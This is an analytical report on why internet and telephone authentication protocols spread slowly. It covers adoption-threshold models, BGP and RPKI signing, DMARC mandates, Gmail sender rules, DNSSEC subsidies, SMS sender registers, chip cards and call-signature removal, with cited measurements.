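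Economists call this delay excess inertia. In the tutorial *Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, Goldberg (2012), a computer scientist who studies routing security, traces it to a 1986 model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner. In that model, people keep an old technology because the benefits of a better one arrive too late to reward the first to switch.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 operators are deciding whether to sign their traffic. An operator that signs gains $1,000 a year for every 1% of operators already signing, so the benefit is $35,000 when 35% sign and $100,000 when they all do. The cost of signing ranges from $20,000 to $70,000 a year, spread evenly across the operators. Every year, each operator signs if the benefit exceeds its cost and stops if it doesn't.

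If nobody signs, the benefit of signing is zero and nobody starts. If a trial persuades 35% of operators to sign, the benefit is $35,000, but only 30% of operators have costs below that, so the share falls to 30%. The benefit then falls to $30,000, which covers the costs of only 20%, and a year later nobody signs. If the trial persuades 45% instead, the share rises to 50%, 60%, 80% and finally 100%. The tipping point is 40%, where the benefit is $40,000 and exactly 40% of operators have costs below it.

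A government subsidy of $10,000 a year for each signing operator lowers the tipping point to 20%. A subsidy of $25,000 a year starts adoption from zero, because the tenth of operators with the lowest costs profit even if nobody else signs. The government can stop paying after three years, when 70% of operators are signing. By then it has spent $27.5 million, and once everyone signs, the operators together gain $55 million a year.

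A large first group can also start the process, especially if its members can't leave. Suppose 25% of operators, with the same range of costs as the rest, commit by contract to signing. Most of them lose money at first, but because they stay, the $25,000 benefit is enough to bring in the tenth of the others with the lowest costs.

| Year | 35% sign, free to leave | 45% sign, free to leave | 25% sign, bound to stay | Nobody signs, $25,000 subsidy |
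|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35% | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 44% | 30% |
| 3 | 0% | 80% | 61% | 70% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A group whose members must stay needs only a little over 20% of operators, about half as many as one whose members can leave. If the benefit depends on share of traffic rather than share of operators, as it probably does for phone calls, a few very large carriers could be enough.

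Adoption can have two stable outcomes even when everyone has the same costs. Lelarge and Bolot's *Network Externalities and the Deployment of Security Features and Protocols* (2008) studies computers that can infect one another. Suppose each of two companies has a 20% chance a year of being infected by an outside attack, an infected company has a 50% chance of infecting the other, and any infection costs a company $100,000. Protection stops outside attacks but not infection from the other company. It is worth $20,000 a year if the other company is protected, but only $18,000 if it isn't, because the buyer may be infected anyway. If protection costs $19,000 a year, each company will therefore buy it only if the other does, so they could settle at both buying or neither buying.

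If protection costs $19,000, each company will buy it only if the other does. In the good outcome both buy and each pays $19,000, while in the bad one neither buys and each expects to lose $28,000. Below $18,000 both companies buy protection, and above $20,000 neither does. Lelarge and Bolot found the same three price ranges in large random networks, where the bad outcome can be many times as costly as the good one. Their model is about infection, not forged senders, but an operator whose neighbours don't sign is in a similar position because it must keep accepting unsigned traffic.

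Real adoption is less all-or-nothing than in these examples. SPF, for example, seems to have levelled off with many domains still not using it. This can happen if some operators gain little from a protocol even if everyone else uses it.

### The cost of refusing unsigned traffic

Ozment and Schechter explain why authentication is harder to introduce than other security features. A receiver must either keep accepting unsigned messages, and so gain little from checking signatures, or refuse them and lose messages from every honest sender who hasn't started signing.

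If operators in the worked example had to refuse unsigned traffic to get any benefit, the tipping point would rise from 40% to 70%. This assumes that each operator would lose $50,000 a year in business if nobody else signed, and that the loss would shrink in proportion as others joined.

Receivers can avoid this loss if they know which senders always sign. Ozment and Schechter suggested that a domain's owner could state in DNS records signed with DNSSEC that the domain always signs its messages. A receiver could then refuse unsigned messages from that domain and still accept them from others. DMARC later did something similar with ordinary DNS records. This would work less well for phone calls, because a signed call can lose its signature on an older link.

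SSH, a program administrators use to control remote computers, largely avoided both problems. A company could get most of the benefit by switching its own machines, without waiting for anyone else. The program also keeps a record of servers that have proved their identity, so it can detect when one of them fails to provide proof.

HTTPS was harder for website owners to adopt, because people visit sites run by organisations they have never dealt with. In 2006 a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but fewer than 300,000 certificates were in use, while .com alone had 40 million names. Ozment and Schechter named subsidies as one way to get past the tipping point. HTTPS use grew after Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away, which is consistent with that.

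### Choosing who goes first

Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, simulated adoption of secure routing on a map of the internet's networks. They measured a network's benefit from adopting as the extra share of its traffic that would be protected from diversion by a single rogue network. A network adopted once this benefit passed a threshold, the same for every network, that represented the cost of switching. Each adoption raised the benefit to others, so they repeated the calculation until no more networks adopted.

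Chan and colleagues started one simulation with the 25 best-connected networks. Nearly every network adopted if the threshold was below 2.3% of traffic, and almost none did if it was above that. The best-connected networks also worked much better as first adopters than US government or university networks, even when those groups were about ten times as large. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds can't be converted into dollars. Their model can therefore compare protocols but can't predict whether operators would adopt any of them.

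Chan and colleagues also suggested dividing a protocol into stages, each worth adopting on its own. Routing has roughly done this, with RPKI origin records first and ASPA now.

Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, doubted that security alone would persuade internet providers to adopt path signing, because a path is protected only when every network along it takes part. They assumed instead that providers care only about revenue from carrying traffic. They proposed that networks that had adopted signing choose a fully signed path whenever it was otherwise as good as an unsigned one, so that providers would win traffic by signing.

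In one simulated case, two providers offered Sprint, a large US carrier, equally good routes to the same customer. One adopted signing in the first round and took the traffic, and the other adopted it in the fourth round to win the traffic back.

Ten early adopters were enough to start a chain of such decisions. Five were large carriers and five were companies that send out a lot of content, including Google and Facebook. Each provider adopted signing if it expected this to increase the traffic it carried for its customers by at least 5%. By the end, 85% of networks had adopted it. Most of these were small networks with no customers of their own, which needed only a simple, one-way version that their providers set up. A fifth of providers never adopted signing, because no rival was competing for their customers' traffic.

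The choice of first group mattered more when signing was expensive. If providers needed a gain of 10% or more, the five best-connected networks had more influence than 200 networks chosen at random. Gill and colleagues proved that finding the best group is computationally intractable, so they used simple rules such as picking the networks with the most connections. Goldberg's tutorial describes later work with Liu on a version of the problem in which a provider adopts once it can reach enough other providers through an unbroken chain of adopters. Goldberg and Liu found an algorithm that picks a first group no larger than a known multiple of the smallest possible size.

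Providers' gains from signing were mostly temporary. One provider's traffic rose to more than 125% of its original value, then fell back to about where it started because its rivals had started signing too. Providers that never signed lost 13% on average. Gill and colleagues also showed that, under some assumptions, a provider can gain by turning signing off again.

In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Bush (2011) objected that the simulation assumed providers always prefer routes through paying customers, when several of the largest carriers had preferred other routes for decades. Bush also asked whether operators would accept a system that gave the registries power over their routing. In a reply under the same title, the team argued that other incentives, such as concern for security, could only add to the effect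 of competition for traffic. This does not answer Bush's worry about the registries, which gives operators a reason not to adopt.

A survey of 100 network operators, cited by Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, is some evidence for the assumption that networks would use security to choose between equally good routes. In the survey, 41% said they would rank security third, after business relationships and route length, while 20% would rank it second and 10% first.

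In a tutorial, Goldberg expected path signing to roll out in about five years, but no major network is known to use BGPsec for live traffic. This is not strong evidence against the simulation, because no group of large networks has gone first. But persuading such a group to go first may be the hardest part of the plan.

### Where operators agree with the models

Operators also say that early adopters gain little. In the 2017 interviews about email authentication, nine administrators from different institutions said the protocols lacked a critical mass of users and the incentives to adopt them were weak. This is a small sample, but their reasons closely match Ozment and Schechter's model. Hallam-Baker likewise argues that internet security protocols have failed mainly for non-technical reasons, including the economics of deployment.

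Operators also fear blocking legitimate traffic, which is why email administrators hesitate over DKIM and network operators put off filtering invalid routes. DNSSEC poses a similar risk to domain owners. According to *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (2013), signing a domain protects people whose resolvers check signatures but makes it unreachable for people whose faulty resolvers can't handle signed records.

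Ozment and Schechter's model covers only part of this fear. In their model, the cost of refusing traffic comes from honest senders who haven't adopted, so it disappears once everyone has. But many of the failures operators describe would continue even then, because they involve senders who have adopted, such as a bank whose signed message goes through a mailing list or a network that publishes a mistaken routing record. In the worked example, a steady loss of $20,000 a year from such failures would raise the tipping point from 40% to 80%.

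### Where the models fall short

Carriers' filings to the FCC include complaints that fit the models well. Ozment and Schechter call users "losers" if they would pay more than they gain by adopting, even though their adoption makes the network as a whole better off. Rural carriers describe themselves similarly when they object to paying for all-IP connections that mainly benefit larger companies. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but this is difficult because the gains are spread over many users.

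Other complaints from operators don't fit the economic models. In the models, any operator can adopt authentication by paying its own costs, but a small carrier that pays to sign its calls still can't deliver them signed over the older links that connect it to larger carriers. The models also leave out how long existing equipment lasts, which was the reason for the cable industry's objection to patching older links. A carrier that expects to replace its switches soon may be sensible to wait, even if signing would be profitable today.

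Filings are poor evidence of actual costs, because companies write them to influence a regulator. Carriers have reason to exaggerate the difficulty of signing calls, and vendors such as TransNexus have reason to understate it.

### Adoption that would take little effort

Routing records can show what happens when adoption is easy. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) examined the 44% of IPv4 address blocks that had no RPKI record in April 2025. It counted a block as ready, meaning it needed minimal technical effort to cover, if its holder's registry account was already set up for RPKI, no smaller block within it was in separate use, and the holder had not passed it on to a customer. By this test, 47% of the uncovered IPv4 blocks and 71% of the uncovered IPv6 blocks were ready.

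76 organisations hold 40% of the ready IPv4 blocks. If the ten largest holders issued records for theirs, the share of all IPv4 blocks with a record would rise from 57.3% to 61.2%. In IPv6, ten organisations could raise the share from 63.4% to 75.3%.

Technical difficulty can't be the main reason these blocks lack records. About 42% of the ready IPv4 blocks belong to organisations that had issued records for other blocks within the past year, so their staff already knew the system. These organisations may gain so little from covering a minor block that even an hour's work doesn't seem worthwhile. Or nobody may have got round to it, as at many of the companies that Google contacted about their plain HTTP traffic. The models don't account for this second kind of delay, because they assume that operators adopt as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost.

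Some of the ready blocks may be harder to cover than they look. Gouda and colleagues worked from public routing data, which doesn't show private connections or backup arrangements that a new record might disrupt. For example, a company may hand its addresses to a protection service during an attack, and a record that doesn't name the service would make the service's routes invalid. Several networks had covered most of their addresses for months or years and then dropped almost all their records. Some may have let the records expire by accident, and others may have run into problems.

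Gouda and colleagues consider lack of awareness a major barrier, but they can't measure it directly. They count an organisation as aware if it has issued an RPKI record in the past 12 months, so one that studied RPKI and rejected it counts as unaware. Their figures by sector suggest that awareness matters. Internet providers had records for 79% of their blocks, compared with 27% for academic networks and 21% for government ones, whose staff are less likely to attend the meetings where engineers discuss routing. But those networks may also have less to gain, and awareness alone has not been enough to get DNSSEC widely adopted.

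The rest of the uncovered blocks are harder to cover. About 27% of them belong to holders who haven't activated RPKI in their registry accounts. In North America, some holders of very old addresses, including parts of the US Department of Defense, must first sign a legal agreement with the registry. Large carriers have often passed address blocks on to customers. A careless record for the whole block could make those customers' routes invalid, and carriers told Gouda and colleagues that coordinating with the customers slowed them considerably. Some contracts require the customer to ask for the record.

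Growth since the study suggests that much of the delay depended on decisions by a few organisations. The ready IPv4 blocks were mostly in the Asia-Pacific region, especially China and Korea, and China Mobile held the most. Most of the latest yearly gain in IPv4 addresses with valid routes came from China. A model in which thousands of operators slowly respond to one another would not have predicted such a jump in one country.

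### Carriers that earn money from illegal calls

Ozment and Schechter assume that a protocol never becomes less valuable to its adopters as others join, which is wrong for a carrier that profits from illegal calls. Carriers charge for the calls they carry, including robocalls with forged numbers, and they lose the income from those robocalls if authentication works. In the worked example, a carrier that stood to lose $80,000 a year in such income would not gain from signing even if every other operator signed.

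The temptation can also grow when most other carriers refuse suspicious calls, because robocallers must then use the carriers that still accept them, and those carriers can charge more. A few such carriers can do a lot of damage, since a small number of companies accounted for most of the illegal calls that ZipDX studied.

A carrier can adopt signing and keep earning money from robocalls, because it chooses each call's attestation level itself. The carriers with the most robocalls among their signed calls still gave most of those calls an A, the highest level. TransNexus says some carriers also remove signatures by sending calls over older links.

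This evidence is circumstantial. A carrier that gives robocalls an A-level attestation may be careless rather than corrupt, and no carrier is likely to tell a regulator that it profits from fraud. The motive is probably much weaker at the largest carriers, which make most of their money from subscribers who want fewer scam calls.

Gill and colleagues expected the pursuit of revenue to speed up adoption, because networks that signed would attract more traffic. Phone carriers don't get this reward, since callers don't choose a route based on whether it preserves signatures. The FCC's proposal that carriers cut off likely sources of illegal calls would instead create a penalty, because a carrier that was cut off would lose its legitimate traffic too.

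## What happened when authentication was required or made the default

Governments, mailbox providers and card companies have all required authentication from people who had been slow to adopt it. We can judge each rule's effect by comparing adoption before and after it and, where possible, by comparing the people it covered with a similar group it did not.

### The US government's email directive

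In October 2017, almost six years after the DMARC standard became public, only about 18% of US federal domains had a DMARC record. That month the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to adopt it. The directive, published on CISA's site as *BOD 18-01*, gave agencies 90 days to publish a record with at least a "none" policy and an address for reports, and a year to move every domain to "reject". Agencies had to file a plan within 30 days and report progress every month, and the department ran its own scans to verify what they reported.

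Agari, an email security vendor, tracked the results. The table combines its final count, from Agari's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018), with earlier counts from eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* (2018).

| Date | Have a DMARC record | Ask receivers to reject failures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 18% | under 10% |
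| November 2017 | 34% | no figure |
| December 2017 | 47% | no figure |
| January 2018 | no figure | 15% |
| July 2018 | 81% | 52% |
| October 2018 | 85% | 74% |

Proofpoint, a rival vendor, got lower numbers. It found that 74% of agencies had published records and 60.5% fully complied with the directive, according to Federal News Network (2018). Even on Proofpoint's count, DMARC use rose from about a fifth to about three quarters in a year.

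Large companies moved much more slowly over the same period. In July 2018, 67% of the Fortune 500 had no DMARC record (MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC*), and only 5% had a "reject" policy. Most had caught up by early 2026, but it took them years, compared with one year for most agencies.

Companies differ from agencies, so a better comparison comes from inside the government. The directive did not apply to certain systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agari's list includes 65 domains belonging to the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and the wider intelligence community. Only four of them had a DMARC record by the deadline, and none had a "reject" policy. Among the other 1,079 domains, 90% had a record and 79% were at "reject". Lack of awareness probably doesn't explain the gap, since agencies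 like the NSA presumably knew about DMARC. The exemption covered only some of these agencies' systems, and Agari does not mark which domains were exempt, but the comparison is still good evidence that the directive made the difference.

The headline figures make the job look easier than it was, because two thirds of the federal domains at "reject" in July 2018 sent no email. Domains that send mail take longer to move to "reject", because an agency first has to find every outside company that sends newsletters, alerts or payslips in its name. Agari's chairman told eWeek that publishing "none", by contrast, takes five minutes. When the deadline passed, 250 of the 278 domains that had no record or were still at "none" were sending mail.

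Agencies also followed the directive's wording closely. It called for "none" and then "reject", without mentioning "quarantine" as a step, and only 15 of the 977 federal domains with a record (about 1.5%) chose "quarantine". Among popular domains in general, which were under no such order, the Karlsruhe team classed about a fifth of records as equivalent to "quarantine".

The gains seem to have lasted. Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, puts adherence among federal civilian agencies at over 99%. The same study found faulty email authentication at 84% of the 915 organisations that Chile has designated as vital, which are under no comparable order. The two groups are very different, since Chile's list includes power companies and hospitals. US state and local governments, which the directive did not bind, are a closer comparison. Valimail (2026), another vendor, counted them together with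 federal agencies and found that only about half of the domains enforced DMARC and nearly 22% had no valid record.

### Gmail's rules for bulk senders

Google has no authority over the companies that send email, but it can refuse to deliver their messages to Gmail's more than 2.5 billion users. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication for all email sent to Gmail addresses. The number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023).

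The same post, by Gmail's product manager for security, announced stricter rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024 these bulk senders had to authenticate their mail properly, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below a threshold. Yahoo introduced matching rules, and Microsoft did the same for its consumer mailboxes, including Outlook.com and Hotmail, in May 2025.

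The results vendors usually quote all come from Google. Kumaran gave them to the journalist Davey Winder shortly before an industry conference in October 2024, and Winder (2024) published them in *Google Confirms New Gmail Security Boost For 2.5 Billion Users*. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, or 265 billion fewer messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders were following best practice.

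If the first two figures cover the same period, unauthenticated mail fell from about 410 billion messages to about 140 billion. Google did not publish the counts, and nobody else can see them. There is also no comparison group, because the rules applied to every bulk sender at once. The fall could include honest companies that began to sign their mail and spammers who gave up on Gmail, both of which make users safer. It could also include spammers who began to sign their mail, which does not.

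DNS records are an independent check on part of this. In the first 60 days of 2024, 2.5 million domains added email authentication or DMARC records, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The share of popular domains with a DMARC record rose by about six percentage points a year from 2020 to 2023, then by about ten a year until 2025. The scans use different lists of domains, but given its size and timing, the acceleration probably came from the new rules.

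Google's rules accept a DMARC policy of "none", and most new adopters went no further. Valimail found that most email marketers chose "none" and didn't list an address for receiving reports. Two years later, Valimail (2026) found that 78% of the domains it studied had a DMARC record and 42% enforced one. Federal agencies also used DMARC, but most ended up at "reject" because their rule eventually required it.

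In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email delivery services, 37% of senders said they did not know about the 2024 requirements, though many of them probably send too little mail to be covered. Google tightened its enforcement of the rules gradually. It stepped up rejections of mail that breaks them only in November 2025, 21 months after the rules took effect, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

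The rules' effect on fraud is less clear. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits new security features in general. The rules also would not stop scams sent from lookalike domains.

### An Indonesian exchange that drops bad routes

The Indonesian internet exchange, IIX, connects 791 networks at 15 sites so they can pass traffic directly to one another. Its route servers, which relay each network's route announcements to the others, drop any that contradict a signed RPKI record. APNIC (2026) calls this a major "forcing function" behind a rise in the share of Indonesian routes with valid records, from under 1% in 2021 to over 90% in 2026.

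The registry's own figures do not support this well. The table is from *Securing The Indonesia Routing Table* (Lumintarjo, 2026), a talk by the chair of Indonesia's address registry.

| Date | Indonesian routes with a valid record |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | 1% |
| August 2021 | 64% |
| July 2023 | 77% |
| February 2024 | 80% |
| February 2025 | 86% |
| February 2026 | 90% |

According to Lumintarjo's slides, the exchange has dropped invalid routes since 2023. By then most of the growth had already happened. Coverage rose by 13 points in the 23 months before July 2023, then took 31 months to rise by another 13. APNIC's account suggests that the exchange instead started dropping invalid routes once coverage had reached 89% or 90%. If that is right, the rule can't have caused the high coverage, which made the rule safe to introduce.

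APNIC's own measurements, in *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025), differ again, showing a rise from 66% to almost 91% in the three months to October 2025. If APNIC weighted routes by the number of addresses in them and the registry did not, a few holders of large blocks could explain the difference.

The rule also gave networks little reason to sign. According to IIX's instructions to members, the exchange accepts valid routes and drops invalid ones, but checks routes with no record against an older, unsigned database. A network that had never created a record could therefore carry on as before if it was in that database, while one that had created an incorrect record risked having its routes dropped.

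The registry's outreach is a more likely cause. Staff emailed members to warn them that their routes were not secure, and added a button to the members' website that fixed a missing record. They credit the campaign with about 3,900 new records, including 3,641 from approaching members one by one.

Comparing other countries in the region makes it even harder to credit the filtering with the spread of valid records. Bangladesh's National Data Centre said it would drop invalid routes after 1 December 2019 (Stilgherrian, in *Telstra to roll out RPKI routing security from June 2020*). By early 2025, valid records covered 98% of Bangladesh's addresses, but they also covered 98% of Pakistan's and 96% of Nepal's, according to slides from APRICOT (2025), a regional conference for network operators.

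Only about 22% of Indonesian networks filtered routes themselves in late 2025, although about 90% of routes were signed. The exchange checks routes for its members, which may give them less reason to filter. In Myanmar the filtering rate was 65%, and APNIC notes that a country's rate can climb quickly once a few large carriers start filtering.

### China signs its routes in a few months

The share of China's routes covered by valid signed records rose from 4% at the start of April 2026 to 81% by July, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* by Kentik, which sells network monitoring. This raised coverage in the whole Asia-Pacific registry region from 55% to 77%.

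Kentik counted the authorisations that China's national registry, CNNIC, had published. Each one allows one network to announce one block of addresses. The total rose from 2,336 on 1 April to 95,535 on 20 July. Ten networks accounted for about half of the increase, and nine of them belong to China Mobile, China Telecom or China Unicom, the three big state-owned carriers. A single file for China Mobile's backbone grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975.

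The records appeared quickly, but the preparation took longer. CNNIC (2026) reports that it held a forum on routing security in October 2025, wrote a deployment guide and trained several hundred people that year. The three carriers had also told APNIC in late 2025 that they planned to extend their use of RPKI, according to APNIC's *Strengthening regional cooperation for an open and interoperable Internet* (2025).

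It is not clear what made them act in April. Kentik does not mention a government order or a deadline, though the government could direct state-owned carriers and a national registry without announcing it. South Korea's registry had also promised to improve routing security, but the country's carriers are private companies, and its coverage was still close to zero when Kentik wrote.

Signing this quickly has risks. North Korea has only four IPv4 routes, and when it introduced a record to cover them, a configuration mistake cut the whole country off from the internet. China seems to have avoided a similar outage.

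China's new records protect its addresses only where other networks filter routes, and they don't make Chinese networks check the routes they receive. In much of Asia, no more than 5% of networks checked routes in early 2026.

### Paying for signed domains in the Netherlands

The Dutch domain registry gave registrars a discount for each .nl domain they signed with DNSSEC, rather than requiring them to sign. By early 2023, about 60% of .nl domains were signed, compared with 4.3% of .com domains. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) attributes the Dutch result to positive incentives, including financial ones.

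Factors other than money probably contributed. More than half of Czech, Norwegian and Swedish domains were also signed, and the Czech and Swedish registries update key fingerprints automatically. All four registries are small enough to deal directly with the registrars that sell most of their domains. Signing also grew quickly in .com, from 1.5 million domains at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023, but more than 95% of .com domains were still unsigned.

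A per-domain discount rewards registrars for signing as many domains as possible, whether or not anyone visits them. APNIC found that just under 3% of the lookups handled by the network company Cloudflare were for signed names. About 30% of users had a resolver that checked signatures, so APNIC estimated that signatures protected about 1% of all lookups. The .nl zone received 0.4% of Cloudflare's lookups, while .com received 46%.

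Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, whose names people look up most, don't sign their main domains. According to APNIC, this is because they think the extra cost and the risk of an outage outweigh the benefit. A discount of a few cents or euros would make no difference to them.

### Registers of text-message names

Businesses can send texts that show a name, such as a bank's, instead of a phone number. Mobile networks have traditionally let senders choose any name. Phones group messages by name, so a forged text can appear in the same thread as the bank's real ones. In December 2021, fraudsters used such texts to steal S$13.7 million from about 790 customers of OCBC, a Singaporean bank.

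Singapore's telecoms regulator opened a voluntary register of sender names for text messages in March 2022. Since 31 January 2023, organisations that want to send texts under a name have had to register it, and texts from unregistered names arrive under the label "Likely-SCAM". The system needs no signatures, because the companies that deliver the texts can look the name up in one list.

The regulator reported that text-message scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The register probably contributed, but this figure overstates its effect. The comparison begins with the OCBC wave, when the number of scams was unusually high, and ends before registration became compulsory. In January 2022 the authorities also told banks to stop putting links in texts to customers, which would have reduced this kind of fraud on its own.

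Scams as a whole kept growing, from 31,728 police-recorded cases in 2022 to 46,563 in 2023. Fraudsters reached many victims through messaging apps and social media, where the register has no effect.

After a voluntary pilot, Australia decided that texts from unregistered sender names would be labelled "Unverified" from 1 July 2026. There is not yet a full year of scam figures to compare with earlier ones.

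### Chip cards and the move to online fraud

Payment cards are the clearest example of where fraud moves after authentication is added. The data on an older card's magnetic stripe never changes, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless. European countries moved to chips years before the United States, where shops did not want to pay for new terminals and banks did not want to pay for new cards.

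In October 2015 the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit-card fraud in American shops. Until then the issuing bank had usually covered it. Under the new rule, the shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could read only the magnetic stripe. No law required shops to buy chip terminals, but those without them now carried a risk that competitors with them did not.

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers fell by about three quarters in the following three years. The Federal Reserve's payments study, which covered all card fraud, had a different result for the first year.

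| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, mainly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Online shops don't read the chip, so a criminal needs only the numbers printed on the card. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, since online shopping was growing and remote fraud was already rising before the change. But a rise of about a third in one year is hard to explain by growth in shopping alone, and online card fraud also rose in the UK after chips were introduced there.

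Petrol stations had longer to comply, because replacing a pump's card reader is expensive. The networks first gave them until 2017, then moved the date to 2020 and again to April 2021. In the meantime, criminals continued to copy cards' magnetic stripes at pumps and use the copies there.

The rule also influenced which kind of card Americans received. Visa's version covered only counterfeit cards, not stolen ones. A PIN would have protected against the use of stolen cards, but most US banks issued chip cards that did not require one.

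### Why some of these rules worked faster than others

Adoption was fastest where a few organisations could make most of the changes. Three carriers and a registry signed most of China's routes in under four months. Dutch registrars could each sign thousands of domains at once, which the domains' owners would probably never have done themselves. The United States has had call-signing deadlines since 2021, but they apply to thousands of carriers, and each carrier's calls also depend on other carriers' equipment.

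Adoption is also easier when one organisation controls something that the others need. Companies that send newsletters have to reach Gmail users, and shops have to accept Visa, so Google and Visa could each set a deadline without a new law. But these companies act in their own interest. The chip rule protected banks from counterfeit fraud but left online shops exposed to more fraud, which the shops usually had to pay for.

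The penalty doesn't have to be heavy. Federal agencies faced no fine, and could formally comply by giving the department a written plan, according to eWeek. But they had to report every month to the department, which could scan their domains to check the reports. It also matters what the penalty is for. The Indonesian exchange penalised wrong records but not missing ones, and signing grew no faster afterwards.

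In almost every case, adopters did only what the rule required. Bulk email senders stopped at a DMARC policy of "none", while federal agencies went on to "reject", as their directive required by a set date. Chinese carriers signed their routes, but the rollout did not require them to check other networks' routes. American carriers largely met their deadlines for signing calls, but those deadlines did not cover older equipment, much of which is still in use. Few adopters seem to go beyond the minimum unless the rule already sets a date for the next step.

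## How partly deployed authentication fails

Rules that require only signing leave receivers to decide how to treat unsigned traffic. For phone calls, the right decision depends on how many legitimate calls arrive signed.

Suppose a carrier receives 10,000 calls and 3% of them show a forged number. Suppose also that none of the forged calls are signed and 55% of the honest ones are, which is about the share TransNexus measured in August 2026. That leaves 4,665 unsigned calls, 300 forged and 4,365 honest. Only about 6% of the unsigned calls are forged, so a carrier that blocked them all would block nearly 15 honest calls for each forged one.

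If s is the share of all calls that are spoofed, and c is the share of honest calls that arrive signed, the share of unsigned calls that are spoofed is:

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × (1 − c))

| Honest calls that arrive signed | Unsigned honest calls | Unsigned spoofed calls | Spoofed share of unsigned calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4,365 | 300 | 6% |
| 95% | 485 | 300 | 38% |
| 99% | 97 | 300 | 76% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 300 | 97% |

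Even at 99%, the carrier would block about one honest call for every three spoofed ones. That assumes 3% of calls are spoofed. If only 1% were, half of the calls it blocked would be honest. Nobody has a good count of spoofed calls. TransNexus classed 3.2% of calls as robocalls in August 2026, but many robocallers use their own numbers, and some people who forge numbers dial by hand.

The FCC tries to avoid this problem by limiting its proposed blocking rule to calls that arrive over a direct IP link. It considers such calls "presumptively unlawful" if they are unsigned, but has no figure for how many lawful calls the rule would block and has asked the industry for one.

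### Falling back to the unsigned form

In internet routing, an attacker can make a network fall back to an unsigned route even when it has a signed one. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, simulated this on a map of 39,056 networks, some of which had adopted path signing. The attacker uses the old, unsigned protocol to falsely announce a direct connection to the victim, which origin checks don't catch.

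In one example, a web hosting company normally reaches Level 3, a large carrier, over a signed route that it pays for. During the attack, the company also receives the false route from a peer, a network that exchanges traffic with it for free. Most operators choose routes by cost first and then by length, so the company switches to the false route. It can't tell that the route is false, because many genuine routes are also unsigned.

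Without any path signing, at least 60% of networks on average kept sending their traffic to the right place during an attack, because the attacker's path is one step longer than the real one and networks prefer short paths. How much signing could improve on this depended mainly on how operators ranked it against cost and path length. The last column of the table covers attacks on 17 large content companies, with between a third and a half of all networks signing.

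| Where operators rank a signed route | Most networks that could avoid the attacker, whoever signs | Gain from signing, content companies |
|---|---|---|
| Above cost and length | almost 100% | at least 26 points |
| Below cost, above length | 89% | at least 9.4 points |
| Below cost and length | 75% | at least 4 points |

The last of these rankings was the most popular in the survey of 100 operators. Its 75% limit would apply even if every network signed, so about a quarter of networks would still send traffic to the attacker until networks stopped accepting unsigned routes. Lychev and colleagues also proved that a network that always prefers signed routes can't be downgraded unless the attacker is already on its signed route.

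The simulation also casts doubt on starting with the best-connected networks, which Chan's and Gill's teams had recommended to get adoption going. When the 13 largest carriers and the small networks that buy from them all signed, about a fifth of all networks, security improved by less than 0.2 percentage points under either of the two lower rankings. Most networks pay to reach these carriers, so they readily choose a false route that costs nothing. Starting with 13 large carriers from the next tier down worked better, but security still improved by only about one point. Gill's team had assumed that networks would use signing only to choose between otherwise equal routes, which is the ranking that protects least. Their plan could therefore have spread signing widely without making routes much safer.

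Partial signing can hurt networks that haven't adopted it. In one example, a Polish internet provider had been choosing the real route because it was shorter than the false one. Its own provider then adopted signing and switched to a signed route that was three steps longer. The real route was now six steps for the Polish network and the false one was five, so it chose the false one. More often, though, unsigned networks became safer because their providers had avoided an attack.

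The map dates from 2012, and the simulation models one attacker at a time. Lychev and colleagues got similar results when they added more than 550,000 links that such maps tend to miss. The simulation can't be compared with live use of path signing because none is known.

### Signatures removed along the route

A phone carrier can turn a signed call into an unsigned one by sending it over an older link. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) reports that only 43.5% of calls arrived signed that month, and the company suspects that some carriers choose older links to "launder their identity". ACA International, which represents debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scam calls take these routes so that carriers are less likely to block them.

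The evidence that call signatures are removed on purpose is thin. Many carriers automatically choose the cheapest route, which may include an older link, and a signature lost that way looks the same as one removed deliberately. TransNexus has a commercial interest in blaming older links, and debt collectors want fewer of their own calls blocked.

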